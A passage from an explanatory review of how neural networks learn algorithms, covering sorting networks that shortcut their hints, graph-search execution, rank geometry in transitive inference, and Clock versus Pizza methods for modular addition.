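$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_t L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

The encoder also receives the current hints at each step. During training these are often the correct hints, but during testing they are always the network's own predictions.

Only the hints specify which sorting algorithm the network should learn. Veličković and colleagues warn that networks trained this way usually don't reproduce the hints perfectly. Their first networks also performed poorly on longer inputs. After training on lists of 16 items, a network of the kind described above scored about 12 per cent on lists of 64, averaged over the four sorting algorithms.

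### Lists that are sorted too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort and recorded the output loss and hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely changed. The network's accuracy on one representative hint was low throughout.

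The output decoder normally runs only at the end, but they then applied it after every step of the processor, which didn't change what the network computed. Out of 64 lists of 16 elements, the decoder already gave a fully sorted list for 5 at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Luck can't explain this, because 16 elements have about 21 trillion orderings.

Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the 64 lists at step 14 and needed all 15 steps for the other 59. It can finish at step 14 only if the last element is already the largest, which is true of one random list in 16, so the expected number was 4.

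After three steps, insertion sort has sorted only the first four elements, and it doesn't reach the last element until step 15. If the network held only the algorithm's current state, the decoder should therefore produce a partly sorted list at step 3. Mylonas and Spyropoulos conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, and call the behaviour "rush-to-output".

As they point out, early decoding doesn't show which procedure the network follows instead, and several would fit. In principle, one round of messages is enough to sort a list. Suppose each element sends its value to every larger element and 0 to the rest. The largest message that reaches 5 is then 4, which is the element 5 should point to. The network could also count how many elements are smaller than each one, as Qi and Zhong's bidirectional transformer did, or improve a rough order over several steps.

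The decoder may also do part of the sorting. According to Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, a surprising amount of computation in CLRS networks happens in the decoding layers. The decoders they describe for pointers give each pair of nodes a score, and one of the operations they use is a maximum. Such a decoder could in principle score how well element $u$ should point to element $v$ by

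$$s(u,v) = v - M\max(u,\ v+\varepsilon)$$

where $M$ is a large number and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than any gap in the list. With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the element 3 in the example list gives 2 a score of −28, 1 a score of −29, itself −32, and every larger element less than that. It correctly points to 2. The same formula gives the right pointer for every other element, so this decoder would sort the list from the values alone.

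An early decode could therefore mean that the values have become easy for the decoder to read, not that the processor has already worked out their order. A network could follow insertion sort while keeping the values readable, though the low hint accuracy makes this less likely. The rise from 5 sorted lists to 52 shows that the processor contributes something after step 2. Applying the decoder to the encoded inputs before any processing would show how much the decoder can do by itself.

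The hint result needs a baseline too. An insertion changes at most three order pointers. For example, when 5 moves in front of 6 in (1,2,3,6,5,4), 5 points to 3, 6 to 5, and 4 to 6. Given the correct current pointers for a list of 16, a network could get at least 13 of the next 16 right by copying them. The hint $j$ is even easier to predict, because it always moves one place to the right. Mylonas and Spyropoulos report a result for only one hint and don't say which, which matters because a low score would mean something different for each.

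### Longer training, with and without hints

The loss curves cover 1,000 training steps, a tenth of what CLRS networks normally get. The output loss often falls first, and the hint loss might have fallen with more training. An earlier experiment by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, suggests that longer training matters. They trained networks for up to 10,000 steps and tested them on lists of 64 elements. After each processor step, they measured how many of the predicted pointers already matched the network's final answer.

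The network trained on hints settled its pointers partly in sequence, while a network trained without hints had almost all of them in place within the first few steps. So hints can lead a network to work more sequentially, at least with this much training. But the hint-trained network's intermediate pointers were poorly related to its final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may have learned the hints as a separate task.

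Partly sequential is still not the same as insertion sort. Halfway through a real run on 64 elements, a pointer is normally final only if the element and its predecessor are both in the first half of the list. This is true of about a quarter of the pointers:

$$\frac{32\cdot31}{64\cdot63} \approx 0.25$$

Comparing the network's whole curve with this one would be a fairer test than looking for any sequential order. It would also be a useful addition to the early-decoding test, which counts only fully sorted lists.

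If predicting the hints and producing the answer are partly separate tasks, a network might sort just as well without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tested this, training networks on lists of up to 16 elements and testing them on lists of 64.

| Training | Correct pointers, insertion sort |
|---|---|
| Standard network with hints | 75.3% ± 5.6 |
| Standard network without hints | 77.3% ± 7.4 |
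| Hint-ReLIC, another way of using hints | 92.7% ± 1.3 |
| Improved network without hints | 90.7% ± 8.2 |
| Improved network without hints, with an extra training target | 98.7% ± 1.1 |

Removing the hints made almost no difference by itself, and most of the gain came from other changes. The improved network had no information about the elements' original positions, which sorting doesn't need. It kept the route that normally returns hint predictions to the processor, but that route could carry any information. The extra target encouraged the network to represent two lists similarly whenever their elements were in the same relative order, as in (3,2,6,1,5,4) and (30,25,90,4,71,50). Any method that sorts by comparing elements takes the same steps on both.

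The best network therefore did use some human knowledge, namely that only relative order matters, but this is true of every comparison sort and doesn't favour insertion sort. The number of processor steps didn't matter much. The improved network without the extra target scored between 89.7 and 91.1 per cent whether it ran for as many steps as insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort. If it had worked like bubble sort, running for bubble sort's much larger number of steps should have helped.

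These results are from 2023, but more recent work also finds that hints have mixed effects. *FloydNet* (2026) reports that hints helped on six CLRS tasks but not on most of the others. Because predicting hints takes more memory, the networks with hints had 8 layers and those without had 32 to 80, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

### Accurate networks that don't follow the algorithm

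Studies of graph algorithms have examined more closely whether networks execute the steps they were trained on. Saldyt and Kambhampati studied breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Breadth-first search starts at one node and marks its neighbours as reached, then their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before going back. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest paths from a starting node by repeatedly improving its distance estimates.

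The researchers calculated weights that make a network run breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford exactly, using only about 500 weights. This shows that the design can express both algorithms and provides a correct version to compare with trained networks. The trained networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate states well only in the early steps, and their attention resembled the exact network's only at the start. Across networks, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely the network followed the algorithm.

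A network can run breadth-first search correctly with a different pattern of attention, so a mismatch with one exact network doesn't prove that the steps differ. The network may also hold the right intermediate state in a form that the hint decoder can't read, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. Their results do show that training doesn't naturally lead to exact execution. When they trained the exact networks further, average accuracy fell to about 81 and 82 per cent in the two experiments, though it varied a lot with the order of the data.

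Networks also learned some algorithms much more easily than others. They reached 92.9 per cent on breadth-first search even when its hints added only one neighbour at a time, compared with 11.7 per cent on depth-first search with simplified hints. Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesise that training works best for algorithms that can do many things at once in a few steps. This would explain the early decoding in sorting. Insertion sort is sequential, but a network can sort a list by comparing all its elements at once, and the output loss doesn't discourage this. However, Saldyt and Kambhampati didn't test sorting, and the three algorithms they did test aren't enough to establish a general rule.

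Networks trained on the Bellman-Ford algorithm can predict a correct answer early and later replace it with a wrong one. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) found that for nearly all nodes whose final pointer was wrong, the network had predicted the right pointer at an earlier step. They found only about one per cent of nodes for which the network was never right. They note that the real algorithm never changes a correct output.

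They also found that the network's internal states were similar for graphs on which Bellman-Ford takes the same steps. To create such graphs, they gave each node $u$ a number $h(u)$ and changed the length of every edge to

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along any path from $s$ to $t$, the added numbers cancel except for $h(s)-h(t)$. All paths between the same two nodes therefore change in length by the same amount, so their order by length stays the same. Because these graphs also have the same shortest paths, their similar internal states don't establish that the network follows the algorithm. A network that computed the answer directly might group them together too. A better test would use graphs that have the same answer but need different steps.

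Closer agreement is possible when the network's design matches the algorithm. In *MINAR* (2026), He, Jenne and colleagues trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman-Ford. Each node in the network takes a minimum over its neighbours, as the algorithm does, and training penalised large weights. The researchers then estimated how much each connection contributed to the output. From 18,240 connections, they recovered a working circuit with 10 parameters, the theoretical minimum for this task.

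When trained on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search at the same time, the network learned to use the distance from Bellman-Ford to decide whether a node had been reached, instead of running a separate search. The concept "reached" would be easy to decode from this network, but the network doesn't compute it the way breadth-first search does.

A network can reproduce every training hint without having learned the algorithm. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 networks on breadth-first search, for which the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. On graphs much deeper than those in training, 6 of the 23 followed the search exactly for some steps and then marked nodes as reached too early, although all six reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. One was exact until step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. The hints provided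 little information about later steps because 99 per cent of the training graphs were at most five steps deep.

The researchers traced the failures to drift in the networks' internal state. When they reset this state every four steps but kept the set of reached nodes, five of the six networks worked correctly. The drift came mainly from an input that gave each node's number of neighbours, and holding that input at a typical value removed every failure. Breadth-first search needs neither this input nor any internal state beyond the set of reached nodes, but training on shallow graphs had never penalised the networks for using them.

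### An insertion sort with the steps built in

One way to prevent this drift is to let a network carry only a few fixed states from one step to the next. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained such networks on several algorithms and got perfect test scores. The restriction also let them prove that the learned algorithms are correct for any input. Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to insertion sort.

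The network joins each element only to its immediate neighbours. Like textbook insertion sort, it moves the inserted element one place at a time, so it sorts by swapping neighbours, as the agents of Bhalla and colleagues do. At every step, each node is in one of six states.

| State | Role |
|---|---|
| $k$ | holds the element that is moving left |
| $i$ | stands immediately to the left of $k$ |
| $j$ | marks where the current insertion began |
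| $j$ and $k$ | both roles, at the start of an insertion |
| next $j$ | marks where the next insertion will begin |
| nothing | has no role at this step |

For every pair of neighbours, the network receives a bit that says which value is larger, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. A learned gate on each edge then decides whether a node takes over its neighbour's value. If $s_v$ is the value at node $v$ and $g_{mv}$ is 1 when the gate from neighbour $m$ is open and 0 otherwise, the new value is

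$$s_v' = \sum_m g_{mv}\,s_m + \Big(1-\sum_m g_{mv}\Big)s_v$$

Suppose the list is (2,3,6,1,5,4) and the element 1 is moving left. The bit shows that 6 is larger than 1, the gates between them open in both directions, and the two swap places. The states $i$ and $k$ then move one place to the left, and the network compares 3 and 1.

When the element reaches its place, the next insertion must start, possibly far away in the list. Messages along the chain travel only one place per step, which is too slow to carry this information. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a virtual node that collects information from all the edges and sends the result to every element. They also trained this node directly to predict whether the current insertion continues or ends.

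After training on lists of 16, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements correctly. This is a strong result because a random list of 128 has an average of 4,064 inversions, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the network typically had to get about 4,000 steps in a row right. Accuracy on whole lists is also a stricter measure than the one Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used when they reached 98.7 per cent without hints, which counted individual pointers. If errors were independent, 98.7 per cent would mean that only about 44 per cent of lists of 64 were entirely correct, but errors probably cluster in some lists, which would make the true share higher.

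Without direct training of the virtual node, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. It still had the virtual node, the comparison bits, and the correct states and values at every training step. The information about when an insertion ends was available, but training on the other targets didn't teach the network to use it. The score of 0 per cent doesn't show how close the network came, because a network that made every swap correctly but never started the second insertion would also score 0. The trained network's accuracy on individual states would help show whether it failed only at that point.

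Anyone who probed the full network for $i$, $j$ or $k$ would find them perfectly, but only because Mylonas and Spyropoulos chose the six states, gave each one a code and trained the network to produce the right code at every step. They also trained the virtual node to signal the end of an insertion. The network learned for itself how to get from one set of states to the next, and that rule works on much longer lists. To show that a network finds the concepts of insertion sort without being given them, researchers would have to start with codes that have no assigned meaning and see whether training turns them into something like $i$, $j$ and $k$. Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave this to future work.

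## Learning a whole order from comparisons of neighbours

Someone who knows that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and they have studied it in children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Researchers can set a neural network the same task. They give it only comparisons of neighbours in a hidden order, never a list to sort, and then test it on items that are further apart.

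As with sorting, more than one algorithm gives the right answers, and Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish two. One walks along the known comparisons from the first item to the second, so distant pairs take more steps and are more prone to error. The other gives every item a rank in advance and compares two ranks. If random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the comparison, two items $d$ places apart come out in the right order with probability

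$$\Phi(d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 3$, this is 63 per cent for neighbours and 98 per cent for items six places apart. Ranks therefore make distant pairs easier, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect, while walking along the comparisons makes them harder.

### A hidden order of fifteen items

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads on hidden orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. Each item had its own token, which gave no clue to its place in the order. An order of 15 items has 14 neighbouring pairs, which make 28 training questions if each pair appears in both directions. Singh kept the other 182 questions, about pairs further apart, for testing.

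The embeddings of the 15 items are 15 points in a 32-dimensional space, so a linear probe could find a direction that orders them by rank even if the points were random, as with the six tokens of the swapping agents. Singh instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out (the first principal component) without using the ranks. If the items line up by rank along this direction, order is the main difference between their embeddings.

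Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the points along component $k$, and $\pi_i$ the position of item $i$ on the first component. Singh's three measures are

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad r = \mathrm{corr}(\pi_i,\, i), \qquad g_{ij} = |\pi_i - \pi_j|$$

The first is the share of variance that lies on the first component, which equals 1 if the points form a straight line. The second is the correlation between an item's position along this component and its true rank. The sign of the correlation is arbitrary because the component could point either way. The third is the distance between two items along the component.

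With 15 items, the correlation between position and rank reached 0.96. The positions looked random before training, and a random order would give a correlation of about 0.22 on average, ignoring the sign, so luck can't explain the result. The distance $g_{ij}$ grew with the difference in rank, but this adds little, because items in order on a line must be further apart when their ranks are. It is more informative that the network's confidence, the gap between its output scores for the right and wrong answers, also grew with the difference in rank.

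The structure did not last. The network answered the training questions correctly almost at once. Its accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance on the first component later rose together, then fell as training continued with the same settings. Singh therefore took all the figures from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on distant pairs. The 0.96 shows that training can produce an ordered line, but not that a network trained for longer would still have one.

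A single line is not the only possible solution. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports networks that solved transitive inference in different ways, which lead to different predictions for behaviour.

### Why a line needs the smallest embeddings

Singh explains the line by weight decay, which favours small weights. The argument assumes that the network reads every comparison from one fixed direction $w$ of length 1, so that an item with embedding $h_i$ has the score $s_i = w \cdot h_i$. Each score must exceed the previous one by at least a margin $\gamma$. Among all embeddings that meet this condition, weight decay is supposed to select those with the smallest total squared length:

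$$\min \sum_i \|h_i\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} - s_i \ge \gamma$$

Suppose there are four items and the margin is 1. Any component of an embedding perpendicular to $w$ adds to its length without changing its score. The minimum-norm solution has no such components, so all four embeddings lie on one line and only their scores remain to be chosen.

| Scores of the four items | Total squared length |
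|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 10 |
| −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 | 8.5 |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 5 |

Nothing beats 5. The cheapest scores average zero, and the squares of such scores add up to the squared differences between all pairs, divided by the number of items. The three neighbouring pairs must differ by at least 1, the two pairs one step further apart by at least 2, and the end items by at least 3. The total is therefore at least

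$$\frac{3\cdot 1^2 + 2\cdot 2^2 + 1\cdot 3^2}{4} = 5$$

Equal spacing reaches all of these minimum differences at once and also gives the right answer for the three pairs that never appeared in training. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models (2025)* offers a similar explanation for why a network would learn one rank per item instead of memorising each pair.

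Singh's networks never formed this arrangement without weight decay, as expected from the argument. The fading of the line is harder to explain, because if the line were the best solution for the whole network under weight decay, further training with the same weight decay should preserve it. Singh notes that the argument concerns the best solution, not the path that training takes. But the argument also reduces the attention and MLP layers to a single fixed direction, although weight decay shrinks their weights too, so the best solution for the whole network may be a different arrangement.

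### Why the ends spread out

The trained networks spaced the items unevenly. Items in the middle bunched together, and the two end items lay further out than a straight trend would put them. Singh attributes this to each inner item appearing in two constraints and each end item in only one, which lets the end items drift outwards more easily.

This can't be right as it stands, because the minimisation problem already has that asymmetry. In the four-item case, the first and last items each appear in one constraint and the middle two each appear in two, yet the solution is still equally spaced. Moving the last item from 1.5 to 2 would still satisfy every constraint, but it would raise the total from 5 to 6.75.

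A soft loss would provide a gain. Singh trained with cross-entropy, which sets no fixed margin. A wider gap always reduces the loss a little, and training balances this against the cost of longer embeddings. Starting from equal spacing of 1, and keeping the scores centred on zero, widening the gap above the $k$-th of $N$ items by a small amount $\delta$ costs

$$k(N-k)\,\delta$$

For four items, this is $3\delta$ at the ends and $4\delta$ in the middle. For fifteen, it is $14\delta$ and $56\delta$. A middle gap costs more to widen because more items have to move away from the centre. One can see the effect by minimising

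$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_{i+1}-s_i)}\big) + 0.05 \sum_i s_i^2$$

for four items. The best scores are about −1.96, −0.55, 0.55 and 1.96, with gaps of 1.4 at the ends and 1.1 in the middle. So Singh is right that the outer gaps are cheaper to widen, but this matters only if training gains something from wider gaps.

Memorisation could have the same effect. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed a simpler model in which only the output weights learn. Its answer for a training pair is

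$$r_j - r_k + t_{jk}$$

the difference between two ranks plus a term that belongs to that pair alone. If $t_{jk}$ supplies part of the required margin, the ranks can supply less. The constraint on the ranks is then soft even when the model fits every training answer exactly.

Cheng and Lippl also devised a task that reveals memorisation, in which an exception to the order creates a loop such as C above D, D above E, and E above C. No set of ranks can represent a loop, so a model that answers all three questions correctly must have memorised something. Adding such a loop to Singh's task would show whether these transformers can memorise pairs alongside an order.

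### Digits, sizes and months in a language model

Singh next looked for ordered lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The items were the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The model received each item on its own, without any question about order. Because a language model's internal states encode much besides order, Singh looked at the first three principal components and used whichever correlated best with rank.

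The digits reached a correlation of 0.81 on the second component. On the first, the digit 0 lay far from the other digits. The months reached only 0.41. The paper describes the digits as the most cleanly recovered of the three, but its summary puts the adjectives first.

There are very few items, and choosing the best of three components raises the correlation expected by chance. The table gives the average absolute correlation expected if the items were unrelated to the order.

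| Items | Reported | By chance, one component | By chance, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 items, small transformer | 0.96 | 0.22 | – |
| 10 digits | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 12 months | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A random order would reach 0.81 for the digits only about once in 75 tries, even with three components to choose from. The result for months equals the average expected by chance. Singh found similar correlations in early and late layers, but this is weak confirmation because each layer builds on the output of the one before.

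Singh interprets the weak result for months as a sign that the calendar is a cycle, which cannot fit on a line. But a correlation of 0.41 with rank is not evidence for a circle either, because if the twelve months formed a perfect circle across two of the three components, the better of the two would have a correlation of at least 0.56. A direct test would compare the positions with the sine and cosine of the time of year.

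Singh also trained linear probes for rank, testing each probe on the one item left out of its training. For digits, R² fell below zero in the middle layers, which is worse than always guessing the average. The probe directions for digits, months and adjectives were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.2. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order. That may be true, but unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so probes that had found only noise would give similar cosines.

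### Changing an item's rank by hand

Singh calls all these observations correlational and leaves interventions to future work. Russin and colleagues ran such interventions on somewhat larger transformers, with four layers and an embedding dimension of 256. Their networks learned many orders over a pool of 300 items, and a cue token indicated which order applied. One order applied to 20 per cent of the training questions.

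The researchers located the direction that encoded rank in this frequent order. If $a$ is an item's position along it, measured from the average, and $v$ is the vector that shifts the position by one unit, then

$$h' = h + (a' - a)\,v$$

moves the item to a new position $a'$ and leaves everything else in place. They made this edit at every layer and every mention of an item, and used edits along random directions as controls.

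Setting $a'$ to 0 erased the rank. Accuracy fell at every distance tested, and the symbolic distance effect disappeared. Setting $a'$ to $-a$ reversed the order. Accuracy dropped below chance, and the distance effect reversed too. Writing in an unrelated order moved the network's answers towards that order, and stronger edits moved them further. These predicted errors are good evidence that the networks used rank.

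The same networks could also reason step by step from comparisons in their input. Erasing the rank direction left this ability mostly intact. Removing the two attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons damaged step-by-step reasoning but not direct answers from memory. A single network can therefore hold both algorithms for transitive inference, in largely separate parts.

Unlike Singh's networks, these trained on pairs at every distance, so the interventions don't show how a network trained only on neighbours works. They also trained without weight decay, which Singh's used, so a usable rank direction can form without it. Russin and colleagues took networks that had already learned to reason about orders and trained them on neighbouring pairs from one new order of seven items. Apart from the pairs they had trained on, these networks did better on distant pairs than on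 close ones, but the earlier training may have taught them to use ranks.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In Qwen3-32B, a much larger relative of the model Singh probed, erasing the rank direction for the populations of US states made direct answers less accurate but did not impair reasoning from comparisons in the prompt. Each result rests on only 90 questions. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly (2024)* pushed internal states towards larger numbers and got a larger answer in up to 73 per cent of cases, counting an increase of any size as a success. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models (2024)* proposes a stricter standard, under which small edits should change the answer a little and large edits a lot, always in the direction of the edit.

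Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that how clearly a layer of Llama-3-8B encoded the order of magnitudes did not match how much the model used it. The order was clearest in the later layers, especially layer 23, but pushing along the magnitude direction there affected comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing in a random direction. In layer 5, where the order was less clear, the ratio was 4.1, although the average change in the probability of an answer was only 2.8 percentage points. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 dimensions fitted to only 26 numbers, which scored a perfect R² in every layer. Cacioli checked it against the first principal component, but other directions might have fitted equally well. The later layers may also use magnitude in a form that a push along one straight line doesn't affect.

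A similar intervention on Singh's networks could test whether they compare items by rank alone or also use memorised pairs. Suppose an experimenter moves the third of the 15 items to a position between the ninth and tenth. If the network uses only rank, its comparisons of item 3 with items 4 to 9 should flip, and the rest should stay the same. If it has also memorised the training pairs, its answer for items 3 and 4 might stay the same while the other five flip.

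## Arithmetic tasks with more than one valid set of steps

The two ways of working out a hidden order tend to produce different mistakes, so a network's behaviour is some evidence of which one it uses. Morrison's formulas 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are equal for every x, so behaviour doesn't show which one a network uses. This makes them a hard case for any method meant to identify a network's algorithm.

### A hundred networks trained on one formula

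In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters extended Morrison's earlier comparison from two networks to 100. Each network had one input, one output, and three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 units. The networks started from different random weights, and all learned to compute 2x+2 for inputs from −50 to 50.

The researchers then used transfer learning, in which earlier training affects how fast a network learns something new. They trained every network further on six pairs of new formulas: 4x+2 and 4x+4, 8x+2 and 8x+8, and so on up to 20x+2 and 20x+20. They counted a network as faster on one formula of a pair if its error was lower on that formula in more than 60 per cent of the batches in the first pass through the data. They attributed 2x+2 to a network if it was faster on the formula ending in +2 in at least five of the six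 pairs, and 2(x+1) if it was faster on the other formula in at least five.

By this rule, 13 networks used 2x+2, 54 used 2(x+1), and 33 fitted neither. If each pair had been equally likely to favour either formula, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have received a label. The labels were also fairly stable. The researchers added two more pairs of formulas and repeated the classification for every choice of six pairs out of the eight, and the results agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

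The other methods the researchers tried could not reproduce these labels. Linear probes decoded both intermediate values, 2x and x+1, perfectly from every hidden layer, as expected, since both are linear functions of the input. Accuracy outside the training range did not differ between the two groups. To compare weights, they first matched up the units of each pair of networks, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Networks with the same label had only slightly more similar weights than networks with different labels, and the difference was too small to predict a network's label reliably.

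### Representational similarity analysis

The remaining method was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. The researcher records a network's representations of several inputs and calculates the distance between each pair of representations. The resulting table of distances doesn't depend on which unit does what, so one can compare networks of different sizes, or a network with a brain. Two networks count as similar if their tables are similar, for instance if the distances in one correlate with those in the other.

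Suppose a layer holds a single number for each of the inputs −2, 1 and 2. If that number is 2x, where x is the input, the layer holds −4, 2 and 4. If it is x+1, the layer holds −1, 2 and 3. The table adds a third possibility, the absolute value of x, for which the layer holds 2, 1 and 2.

| Value in the layer | Distance between −2 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 2 | 8 |
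| x+1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| x without its sign | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only by a factor of two, so their correlation is exactly 1. RSA based on correlation therefore can't distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), even in ideal networks that each encode only their intermediate value. The third row correlates with the first at −0.76, so the method can detect a difference when one concept is not a linear function of the other.

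Morrison and colleagues used five standard measures of similarity and found no significant difference between pairs of networks with the same label and pairs with different labels. A classifier that labelled each network after its nearest neighbours was 65 to 74 per cent accurate, against a baseline of 70 per cent. For this task, the failure to separate the labels is weak evidence about the networks, because the two algorithms hardly differ in anything RSA measures.

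The result was similar for image networks, where the algorithms were less trivially alike. These networks had to treat four shapes as two groups, which a network can do by detecting each group as a whole or each shape separately. A network with group detectors should be slow to learn a new grouping. Based on learning speed, 29 of the 60 networks trained on flat shapes were classified as having group detectors and 24 as having separate shape detectors. For three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 20 and 36. Again, neither RSA nor decoding distinguished the two types.

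### What learning speed measures

Transfer learning found differences that the other methods missed, but it is less clear that the networks use different algorithms. The coin-flip calculation treats the six pairs as independent, although they closely resemble one another. Any property that makes a network faster on 4x+4 than on 4x+2 will probably also make it faster on 8x+8 than on 8x+2. The result therefore shows that the networks differ consistently, but not how.

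One simple candidate is the place where the constant 2 enters the network. Suppose a network doubles its slope by doubling the weights of its last layer. If earlier layers added the constant, it doubles too, and the network computes roughly 4x+4. If the last layer adds the constant separately, it stays at 2, and the network computes roughly 4x+2. This would be a difference in the network's parts, which one could check by measuring how much each layer contributes to the constant. The researchers tried to predict the labels from all 101 weights and got at most 65 per cent right on the best of 100 splits of the data, but they had only 80 networks to train the classifier on, which is few for so many weights.

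A tiny network that Morrison and colleagues built by hand shows that learning speed does not always reflect what a network's parts compute. The network multiplies the input by one weight and adds another, and both weights are 2, so its parts correspond to 2x+2. With ordinary training it learned 4x+2 faster than 4x+4, as expected. The researchers then changed the training rule to penalise differences between the two weights, and the same network learned 4x+4 faster, because the penalty favours the equal weights that 4x+4 requires.

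They describe this as a dilemma: either transfer learning gives the wrong result for this network, or the algorithm a network implements depends on how it would learn next. Under Morrison's definition, the second is true. The first seems better when the question is which quantities a network computes between input and output, because changing the training rule does not change how the network currently turns an input into an output.

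### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition has more possible methods. It works like ordinary addition except that the numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, which uses the numbers 0 to 58.

Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in 2023 that a transformer can solve this task by rotation. It places the numbers on a circle, giving the number $a$ the embedding

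$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where $p$ is the size of the clock and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network then adds the two angles with the rules

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 stands at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

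With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong one. For 59 numbers, the scores are 1 and $\cos(2\pi/59)$, or about 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores, since a wrong answer that scores near 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

The rotation rules require the network to multiply values from one input by values from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies attention weights by the values it copies. Zhong and colleagues tested transformers with constant attention, which can only average the two embeddings. These networks also learned to add, using a method the researchers call the Pizza algorithm.

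### The midpoint method

The average of two points on the circle lies inside it, at

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 6 is at 195°, and the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the opposite side, at 15°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can double angles with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and an MLP can produce absolute values by adding $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's output for every possible input, which doesn't show how the MLP computes it.

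The final scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

and the extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Score of the right answer, Clock | Score of the right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

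On a circle of 12 numbers, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, as are 11 and 5, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The first pair sums to 2 and the second to 4, but a network that has only the midpoint can't distinguish them. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause the same problem. Using more circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

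### Measuring the difference, and changing it

The researchers used two measures to classify many networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a small change to each input's embedding affects the score of an answer. A Pizza network averages the embeddings first, so a given change has the same effect on either input and the measure is close to 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the other input. The Pizza network they studied most closely scored 99.4 per cent, and the Clock network 33.4 per cent.

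Distance irrelevance looks at the scores of right answers. If $L_{ab}$ is the score for $a+b$, the measure is

$$\frac{\text{average spread of } L_{ab} \text{ among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of } L_{ab} \text{ among all pairs}}$$

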